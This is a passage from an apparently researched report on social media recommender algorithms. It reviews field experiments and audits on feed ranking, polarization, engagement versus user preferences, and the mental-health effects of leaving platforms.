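By January 2026 TikTok seemed to lean to the left instead. Pecher and colleagues ran four accounts that liked left- and right-wing videos equally, and the political videos they received were overwhelmingly left-leaning. This may not reflect a lasting bias, because there were so few accounts and political events in the US were driving what people posted. A political skew that reverses within 15 months more likely comes from changes in what people upload and respond to than from a fixed bias in the software.

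None of the audits of X or TikTok used counterfactual bots. In such a test on X, two bots would copy a real user's likes and follows for a few weeks, then one would keep copying the user while the other responded to posts at random. If the random bot's feed became more toxic than the other bot's, the recommender would be adding hostility beyond what the user's own behavior accounted for.

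## What field experiments find about beliefs and attitudes

Audits record what a recommender shows, but not whether seeing it changes anyone's mind. To find out, researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds and surveyed them afterwards. Their results are the best test, at least for politics, of the sixth premise in the argument for concern, that the effects on people are substantial.

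Many of the surveys measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. They usually use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees.

### The 2020 election experiments

The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from a partnership between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the default algorithm. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

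Over the three months, the chronological feed reduced time spent on Facebook by 21%, according to *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023). It also increased the share of Facebook posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced exposure to uncivil posts by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Yet people with chronological feeds did not differ significantly from other participants in polarization or other key political attitudes.

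Other experiments in the project removed or reduced one kind of post. Guess also led the experiment on reshared posts. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed users less from people and pages that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political ads (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*), and Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed sources that had repeatedly posted falsehoods (*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*).

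| Change to the feed | Participants | Length | What people then saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 23,000 (Facebook), 21,000 (Instagram) | 3 months | More political and untrustworthy posts |
| No reshared posts | 23,000 (Facebook) | 3 months | Untrustworthy news down from 6.2% to 2.5% |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 (Facebook) | 3 months | Such posts down by about a third |
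| No political ads | 36,906 (Facebook), 25,925 (Instagram) | 6 weeks | No political ads |
| No repeat sources of falsehoods | Nearly 16,000 (both) | 3 months | Such posts down by about 70% |

None of the five changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

Eckles, who used to work at Facebook, had predicted effects of 0.02 s.d. or less on the survey outcomes in the first three experiments. The standard errors were 0.01 s.d. or more, so by the three-standard-error rule the experiments could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.03 s.d. The experiments are good evidence against a large effect within three months, but they can't distinguish a tiny effect from none.

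In the results that Eckles prefers, which the researchers did not weight to represent all US users, the chronological feed did lower knowledge of the news, by 0.035 standard deviations. Removing reshared posts also lowered it, because more of those posts came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

The chronological feed also only approximates life without a recommender. Iyer reports that people given the chronological feed spent about two more hours on TikTok and nearly six more on YouTube over the study, so other recommenders filled some of their time. The feed also showed more untrustworthy posts and fewer uncivil ones, which could have had opposite effects on attitudes that partly canceled out.

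The most recent experiment made a smaller change, removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). In the US, 23% of accounts received nearly 80% of the posts from untrustworthy sources. The heaviest consumers didn't change their beliefs either, though the estimates for them are less precise. A source counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had flagged it at least twice, so the experiment doesn't show how misleading posts that nobody flagged affect beliefs.

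Evidence from outside Meta is similar. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which YouTube recommendations had little effect on polarization. Participants used a simulated platform for a short time, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of years of use.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

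Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that people wrongly hold algorithms largely responsible for exposure to false content and wrongly see social media as a primary cause of polarization. They base this partly on the chronological-feed experiment, in which the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed.

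Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that this was not Facebook's normal algorithm. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of claims about voter fraud. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but did not report that the system had changed partway through the experiment.

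By a rough calculation, the normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed without the emergency changes, but by 22% to 32% instead of 41%. The algorithmic feed had 59.1% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut that content by 24% throughout the study, the figure without them would have been 59.1 / 0.76 = 78%. If they did not start until election day, they covered 50 of the 90 days, and the figure would have been about 68%. The two teams measured untrustworthiness differently, so these numbers are only a guide.

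The correction matters less for the finding on attitudes. The emergency changes made the two feeds differ more in untrustworthy content than they normally would, and attitudes still did not differ. But the changes may also have reduced other material, such as partisan news, and an experiment using the normal algorithm might have found that this material affected attitudes. Bagchi and colleagues also point out that researchers publish their plans before an experiment, but platforms do not have to announce changes to their algorithms, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed during the experiment.

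### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did not need X's help to run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, because in 2023 X let people choose between the algorithmic For You feed and the chronological Following feed. That summer, the researchers recruited active US users, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample contains the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% of whom said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed.

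About three quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the study, and the rest the chronological one. There were therefore two experiments in one, switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it and on for people who hadn't. (The Facebook experiment only switched it off.)

Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 s.d. It also moved an index of attitudes on policy and current events by 0.12 s.d. in a conservative direction, which would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Within the index, the effect was 0.11 s.d. for policy priorities, 0.08 for attitudes on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and 0.12 for attitudes on the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change any of these attitudes. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarization.

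The raw percentages make the asymmetry easier to see:

| Share of users who | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

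After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on looked much like those who had been using it all along.

The test of switching off included 3,759 people and the test of switching on included 1,206, so a lack of data can't explain why switching off had no effect. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the attitude index would have moved by about −0.12 s.d. The estimate was +0.017, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

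The result for switching the algorithm on is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 s.d., so the true effect could be as small as a third of the estimate. The change seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, but the sample was too small to confirm this. The result also comes from one platform during one summer, when the owner's preferences may have affected the algorithm.

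### What "no effect when switched off" can mean

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. Their browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that volunteers would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists accounted for 27.3% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organizations accounted for 11.3% and 26.7%. People who had switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. At the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

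Suppose the algorithm recommends an activist's account in January, and people follow it. If researchers switch the algorithm off for some of them in June, those people still see the activist's posts. Comparing them with people who still have the algorithm will then show no difference, even though the algorithm led both groups to the activist.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people following any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, but raised the shares holding the two opinions in the table by 5.5 and 7.4 points. All three estimates are imprecise, and people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them. Still, some people seem to have changed their views without following anyone new. Their new views may have lasted because people don't forget an argument when their feed changes.

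The two groups also differed before the study began. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more likely to have a college degree and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. A direct test of their explanation would be to switch the algorithm off for some long-time users and remove the accounts it had led them to follow.

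The null result from switching off Facebook's algorithm doesn't support the conclusion that the algorithm had no influence on attitudes. Facebook's participants were used to an algorithmic feed, like the people on X who switched theirs off, and the X experiment also found no effect in that group. The Facebook result is what one would expect whether the algorithm never affected attitudes or had already done so years earlier. Neither experiment is evidence that Facebook's algorithm did have an early effect, however, since X carries more politics and may promote different posts.

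Experiments that pay people to leave a platform remove the followed accounts along with the algorithm. According to Gauthier and colleagues, leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization, and leaving it before the 2020 election lowered reported support for Trump, though the second effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Both results fit the explanation about followed accounts. But people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts, their groups and the ads, so nobody can tell how much of either effect came from ranking.

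### Changing what the feed rewards

Other experiments kept the algorithmic feed but changed how it ranked posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's For You feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. After three days with the feed unchanged, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added more for others.

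People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero (the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06), but chance is a less likely explanation because two separate experiments with opposite treatments found opposite effects of similar size. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, but not when they were surveyed afterwards. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the extra warmth lasted.

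The size of the change may explain why this experiment found an effect and the Facebook experiment that removed untrustworthy sources did not. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 posts a day. That is about a tenth of the feed, compared with just over 1% on Facebook. Piccardi and colleagues also selected posts for their hostility, whereas many posts from an untrustworthy source may have nothing to do with the other party.

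*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers. A browser extension again rearranged the feeds of the 9,386 participants.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
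| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Also lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 s.d. |
| Challenging stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones that defy party stereotypes | Lower, not significant |
| Diverse approval | Swapped political posts for ones both parties would value | Lower, not significant |
| Add news | Added posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 s.d. |
| **All five together** | | **−0.027 s.d.** |

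The combined effect was to narrow the thermometer gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees. People felt warmer toward the other side and slightly cooler toward their own. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce engagement. The rise on X suggests that its own ranking wasn't maximizing time spent, since rearranging the posts should otherwise have reduced it. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes.

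The evidence on polarization is encouraging but thin. Stray and colleagues prespecified ten main outcomes, and the result for polarization was significant only at the 5% level. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one outcome reaching that level. All five estimates are in the same direction, but they aren't independent because they share a control group. Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension completed the final survey, although dropout did not differ noticeably between the groups.

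These experiments compare the platforms' rankings with designs meant to reduce hostility. A feed full of thoughtful posts could lower polarization even if the default feed hadn't raised it. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. Political posts as a whole drew more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement may increase hostility mainly by showing people more political posts.

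William Brady's team tested engagement ranking on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X that lets outsiders build feeds. The team gave 2,000 users one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that a feed ranked by predicted engagement showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users given the engagement feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. The third feed limited the reach of very frequent posters and toxic posts, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did.

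The evidence is strongest that engagement ranking changes what people see, and next strongest that it changes what they believe about other people. Effects on their own political attitudes are smaller and less consistent. The sixth premise is right about exposure, but "substantial" overstates most of the effects on attitudes measured so far.

### From a small average to billions of people

People who worry about recommenders often reply that a small effect becomes enormous on a platform with billions of users. Suppose opinion on some question follows a bell curve centered on the dividing line between yes and no. A shift of 0.027 standard deviations would move about 1% of people across the line, or roughly 20 million people on a platform with 2 billion users.

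The multiplication is valid only if the average applies to all 2 billion people. The participants were Americans who had agreed to take part in a study, mostly during election campaigns, and much of the world has no two-party system to polarize. The effects must also be in the same direction. If a feed moved Republicans 0.12 s.d. to the right and Democrats 0.12 s.d. to the left, the national average would not change, but the gap between the parties would grow by 0.24 s.d. The average can therefore be near zero even when the effects are large, and a small average can also come from a few people who changed a lot.

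Twenty million changed survey answers also do not mean 20 million changed votes. Suppose a fifth of a country's voters use X actively and its algorithm shifts each of them by 0.12 s.d. About 5% of those users, or 1% of all voters, would switch sides on some issue. If one in ten of them then switched parties, the algorithm would have changed 0.1% of votes, which could decide only a very close election. The one-in-ten figure is invented and may be too high, since party identification did not change in the X experiment.

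Stray and colleagues instead compare the effect with the long-term growth of the thermometer gap in the United States, which has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades. A reduction of 1.5 degrees reverses about two and a half years of that growth, but it is only a sixteenth of the 24 degrees that this rate adds over forty years. A new ranking could therefore be worth adopting even if the old one caused little of the problem.

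The measured effects could also be underestimates. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge worked only on desktop computers, and participants needed to do at least 30% of their social media use there. If the effect is proportional to the share of use that changes, someone at that minimum would have an effect about three times as large if they also got the new ranking on their phone. For someone whose original effect was average, that would be about 0.09 s.d.

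### What trials of individuals can't detect

Like a company's A/B tests, these experiments miss effects that reach both groups, for example through friends. The chronological-feed experiment included about 23,000 of Facebook's 231 million adult US accounts, or about one in 10,000. Someone with 300 friends would have had, on average, 0.03 friends in the study. The other friends went on sharing what the algorithm showed them, so posts it favored could still reach people with chronological feeds. If everyone had switched to chronological feeds, those friends would have shared different things, and the effect on each person might have been larger.

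Creators had no reason to adapt either. A politician who gains reach by insulting opponents won't stop because one follower in 10,000 has a feed that ignores insults, but might if every follower had one. News outlets face the same pressure. On X, posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. An outlet that loses that much exposure may write angrier headlines, cut staff or leave the platform, and its readers will notice the change whichever feed they use. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to be more effective if a whole platform adopts them, because creators and outlets would respond. They may be right, but creators could also learn to imitate the signs of compassion and reasoning that the software rewards, much as they once learned to make clickbait.

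Another limit is that seven weeks, or even six months, is short compared with the years over which people form their politics. Stray and colleagues argue that their experiment was long enough, because users generally adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. That may be true of how people use an app, but a teenager's first political opinions could take much longer to form, and these experiments recruited adults.

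Platforms could learn more by changing the feed for whole countries or regions at different times, which would let friends, creators and newsrooms respond. But an experiment across 40 countries would have 40 units to compare instead of 23,000, and a war or recession in one country could outweigh the effect of the feed. Posts also cross borders, so an Austrian newspaper with many readers in Germany would be writing for both versions of the feed.

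## Whether engagement reflects what people want

The seventh premise in the argument for concern is that engagement differs from what people want, so a recommender that increases it is not necessarily serving them. This question is separate from whether feeds change political attitudes, because a feed could have no effect on someone's politics and still take up an hour they would rather have spent on something else.

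### The case for trusting engagement

Using Instagram is voluntary, and someone who watches a cooking video to the end gives up other ways to spend that time. They give up nothing by saying in a survey that they want more documentaries. This reasoning, which economists call revealed preference, treats choices as the best evidence of what people value. Companies reason this way too. In July 2026, Susan Li told Meta's investors that reshares and time spent were "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". People who have used an app for years have also had many chances to learn whether it is worth their time.

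The argument is strongest if people scroll because they enjoy it. But there are at least three other reasons, and each leads to different choices when someone can decide in advance:

| Reason for scrolling | What the person would choose in advance | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | About as much use as now | They ignore a free time limit |
| Habit | More, less or the same | A temporary cut in use leads to lower use afterwards |
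| Lapse of self-control | Less use | They pay for a tool that stops them |
| Fear of missing out | That nobody used it | They want money to leave alone, but would pay for everyone to leave |

A platform's logs look the same in all four cases. Habit is harmless in itself, since someone may be glad to have a habit of reading the news every morning. But Common Sense Media's *Recommendation Systems in Social Media* compares checking a feed to playing a slot machine, because people keep going without knowing when the next reward will come.

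### How use can rise while its value falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad.

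Their model gives each person two selves. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform and has a limited appetite for it. The impulsive self reacts only to the video on the screen, and if that video is gripping enough, the person goes on to the next one without deciding to. The formulas are

value of a visit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*)

length of a visit = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

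Here *v* is what a video is worth to the reflective self and *W* is what the person could have gained by doing something else. After each video, *q* is the probability that the reflective self still wants more, and *p* is the probability that the impulsive self carries on regardless. The first part of each formula covers the videos the person wanted, and the second covers those they watched after they stopped wanting more.

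Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.8, and the platform makes its videos more gripping without making them any better:

| Chance *p* that a video grips | Videos per visit | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | The person stays away |

Visits get 50% longer while their value falls to zero. At *p* = 0.75 a visit would be worth −0.5, so the person quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only *p*, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

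Now suppose the platform instead makes its videos interesting for longer, raising *q* to 0.867 and keeping *p* at zero. Visits again last 7.5 videos, but each visit is worth 3.75. An A/B test of visit length would give the same result for both changes. Tracking return visits wouldn't help much to tell them apart either, because the person in the first case keeps coming back until they quit. Among millions of users, some would quit sooner than others, so the platform would at least see retention start to fall.

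More gripping videos can also be better ones. If *v* rises with *p*, from 1.5 to a maximum of 2.3, the value of a visit rises to 3.5 at *p* = 0.5 and then falls, reaching zero at about *p* = 0.86. Engagement keeps rising throughout, so the platform can't tell from engagement that it should stop raising *p* at 0.5.

The platform in this model aims to make people happy, but it can observe only what they do. The model shows that engagement and value can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the real ones, which is debatable. Someone who plans to read philosophy every evening but watches football instead may have been wrong about what they enjoy.

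### Asking Twitter users about each tweet

One way to compare people's behavior with their considered views is to ask them about the posts an algorithm chose for them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers mixed these with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, and asked the person whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

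Twitter's own A/B tests had found that its ranking algorithm increased time on the site, but people rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 s.d. higher overall than the tweets in the chronological set. They rated its political tweets 0.18 s.d. lower than those in the chronological set. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.75 s.d., and made readers angrier, by 0.37 s.d.

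Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, ranked by what each person said they wanted to see. Its tweets were less angry and made readers happier. It also contained fewer hostile political tweets, but mostly because people had rejected attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side made up about the same share of political tweets as before. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile one avoided much of this problem. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person, so a platform choosing from thousands might get different results.

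### Paying people to stop, and letting them stop themselves

Ratings require little of the people who give them, so economists have looked for choices that reveal what people want on reflection. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) summarize an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

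To test for habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To test for self-control problems, they let other participants set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Participants didn't have to use the limits and earned nothing for doing so, yet 89% used them, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that they didn't want to spend as much time on the apps as they did.

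Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of people and over 100 minutes for 13%.

They estimate that this overuse costs each person $4.62 over three weeks, or about 28 cents for each of the nearly 17 excess hours. People seem to lose a lot of time to lapses of self-control, but most of those hours are only slightly worse than they would have been otherwise.

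The 31% estimate is uncertain because it depends on the model as well as the experiment, participants volunteered, and the survey walked them through setting limits. Short videos have also spread widely since 2020. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of ranking, which matters more for the argument about recommenders. Web browsers have no feed of their own, and people can lose track of time in a chronological feed or a group chat too.

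### Platforms that users would pay to be rid of

Fear of missing out requires a different test, because a person who feels it makes a sensible choice by staying. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The researchers would later draw a price at random and make a real offer only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. The table shows the average answers of people who used each platform:

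| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student leaves and everyone else stays | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The student leaves after other participants have been asked to | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave, including this one | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is the usual measure of a product's worth, and by that measure both platforms are valuable, but the last row points to the opposite conclusion. Together, the two rows imply that the average TikTok user is $24 better off on a campus without TikTok than on the app, and $55 better off on the app than as the only one to leave. Being the only one to leave is therefore $79 worse than a campus without TikTok.

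Students valued navigation apps even when the alternative was everyone losing them. This makes it less likely that they simply dislike technology or that the method always produces negative values.

The averages in the last row hide disagreement, since 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary by the same economists, reports on a simpler question, whether students would prefer a world without the platform. Among users, 33% said yes for TikTok and 57% for Instagram, which reverses the order of the two platforms. Both methods find many people who feel trapped, but neither can establish whether they are a majority.

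Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The researchers had promised to carry out a mass deactivation only if they recruited two thirds of a university's students, and participants thought there was about a 45% chance of this happening for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more, so doubt probably made the result look weaker than it was.

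Among users who wished a platform didn't exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. This can happen without a recommender, because people can worry about missing their friends' posts whatever order the posts appear in. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a theory in which influential people join a platform first, and reluctant people follow once the social disadvantages of staying away become too great.

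### What happens to people's mood when they leave

If people spend more time on a platform than is good for them, leaving might make them feel better. The largest trials of this were part of the 2020 election project by Meta and outside academics. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

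Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three feelings by 0.060 s.d., and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 s.d. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. The Facebook effect is 22% as large as that of an average psychological treatment, and the Instagram effect is 15% as large. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 s.d., but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

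Participants mostly switched to other apps. Those who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it but about as long on their phones as before. Those who left Facebook gained 37 minutes a day, of which they spent only 9 away from phone apps. The Instagram trial is therefore closer to a comparison of Instagram with other feeds than to a test of life without feeds. Participants also left while their friends stayed, the situation that students in the campus experiment wanted $47 or $55 to accept. The benefit could be larger if everyone left together.

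The designs of smaller studies from 2025 and 2026 explain much of their apparent disagreement. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four experiments in which researchers told young adults to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve, but the vast majority exceeded their limits. Even combined, the experiments had just over 870 participants, so they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 s.d. or larger, more than three times the effect of leaving Facebook.

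Direct Message News' *Cutting social media for one week dropped depressive symptoms 24.8 percent* (2026) describes a study of people aged 18 to 24 in which anxiety also fell by 16%. According to the study, *Social media detox and youth mental health*, the week off was optional. People who choose a detox probably expect it to help, and some who feel unusually bad one week will feel better the next whatever they do.

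### Trials with teenagers

Researchers have hardly tested how cutting back on social media affects teenagers, the group parents and lawmakers worry about most. ScienceBlog reports that Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Candice Odgers collected 40 randomized experiments on cutting back and found none that included the age group covered by bans such as Australia's.

Trials with teenagers now exist, but they are small. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* describes an experiment in which 269 people aged 13 to 17 faced a decision each time they opened an app. *A Pilot Randomised Trial on Smartphone and Social Media Abstinence* enrolled 82 British adolescents in a test of 21 days without smartphones or social media. With 41 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.66 s.d. or more, which is eleven times the effect of leaving Facebook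 on adults.

The British government commissioned a one-month pilot of three social media restrictions. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes the pilot as qualitative research. ICTbusiness's *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports that teenagers in the 309 households said they slept and concentrated better. The pilot is more useful for learning how families cope with restrictions than for measuring effects.

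A trial in Bradford, England, should provide much better evidence. It will recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 from ten schools, according to *UK teens to have social media curfew in world-first mental health study* (St John's College, Cambridge). An app will cap daily use and block social media at night for half of the year groups. The trial's official registration, *The IRL Trial* (ISRCTN), lists anxiety as the main outcome. Because whole year groups are restricted together, pupils will have less reason to fear missing out than someone who quits alone. The drawback is that the trial will have only 30 groups to compare, three from each school.

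### How far the sceptics are right

Sceptics can point out that every well-measured effect on average mood is small. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* describes a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents in which digital technology use explained 0.4% of the variation in well-being (a correlation of about 0.06), about as much as eating potatoes. Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, argues that time on social media barely predicts young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school.

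The average effect can be small while the effect on some people is larger. Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026) reports that young adults who use social media heavily and have symptoms of depression or anxiety may benefit from cutting back. However, Brown (2026), in *A 'Goldilocks' Effect for Online Teens?*, describes a very large study in which moderate users did better than both heavy users and abstainers. This finding is a correlation, and in the 2020 deactivation trials, the results of standard correlational analyses differed unpredictably from the experimental results.

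Mood is also an imperfect measure of what people want. Reading about a war makes most people sadder, but many would still choose to know about it. Someone can also regret an evening spent watching videos without being less happy that month.

Another objection is that stated preferences are unreliable too. The Twitter users' ratings favored their own political side, and the students' answers changed with the question. This objection is weaker against the time limits, because people used them without payment and many were willing to pay for more.

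The sceptics' best evidence may be that people refuse to give up a social media platform for modest sums. Of the 673,388 people who clicked on Facebook's invitation, only 6% agreed to deactivate for $25 a week and finished enrolling, though many of the rest may just have lost interest in the survey. Allcott and colleagues cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year to its American users, compared with a loss of about $20 billion from overuse of all social media.

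But fear of missing out would also lead people to demand a high price for quitting a platform while others stay, and the usual method counts that fear as a benefit. The value people report also depends on how researchers ask. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, finds that people would pay far less to use a platform than they demand to give it up.

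The seventh premise is therefore true of part of engagement, perhaps a third of it among the adults in the 2020 experiment. The revealed-preference argument supports a narrower conclusion than its defenders want. Keeping an app shows that a person finds it worth having overall, given that their friends have it too, but not that the last 20 minutes of each visit were worth it. A better recommender often works by adding minutes to the end of a visit.

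When a new ranking increases watch time, a company could test whether people welcome the extra minutes by offering both groups in the A/B test a free tool for limiting their time. If people with the new ranking set stricter limits than the other group, it was probably keeping them watching longer than they wanted. Looser limits would mean that they had found more they wanted to watch.

### The controls that platforms offer

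Platforms have begun to let people describe what they want instead of inferring it all from behavior. Instagram accepts written instructions on a page called "Your Algo", and Facebook has a similar feature, "Shape Your Feed". In July Meta reported "over 80% retention among users who engage with" the Facebook feature, but did not say how many people that was. Eighty percent would be 1.6 million people if one in 1,000 of Facebook's 2 billion daily users had tried the feature, and 160 million if one in ten had.

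People who seek out such a page are more likely to keep using it, so the retention figure is weak evidence of whether it would help everyone else. Meta also didn't explain how much an instruction counts when it conflicts with predicted engagement. Asking for fewer angry political posts could give someone a feed closer to what they want, as the Twitter ratings suggest, but a person who asks for woodworking could still get the woodworking videos that are hardest to stop watching.

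Time limits address that problem more directly. Most large platforms and phones offer them, but Allcott and colleagues write that people rarely use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. In their experiment, where a survey guided people through the choice, nearly nine in ten set limits. The researchers suggest that regulators could require platforms to prompt users regularly, or to set a default limit that users can change.

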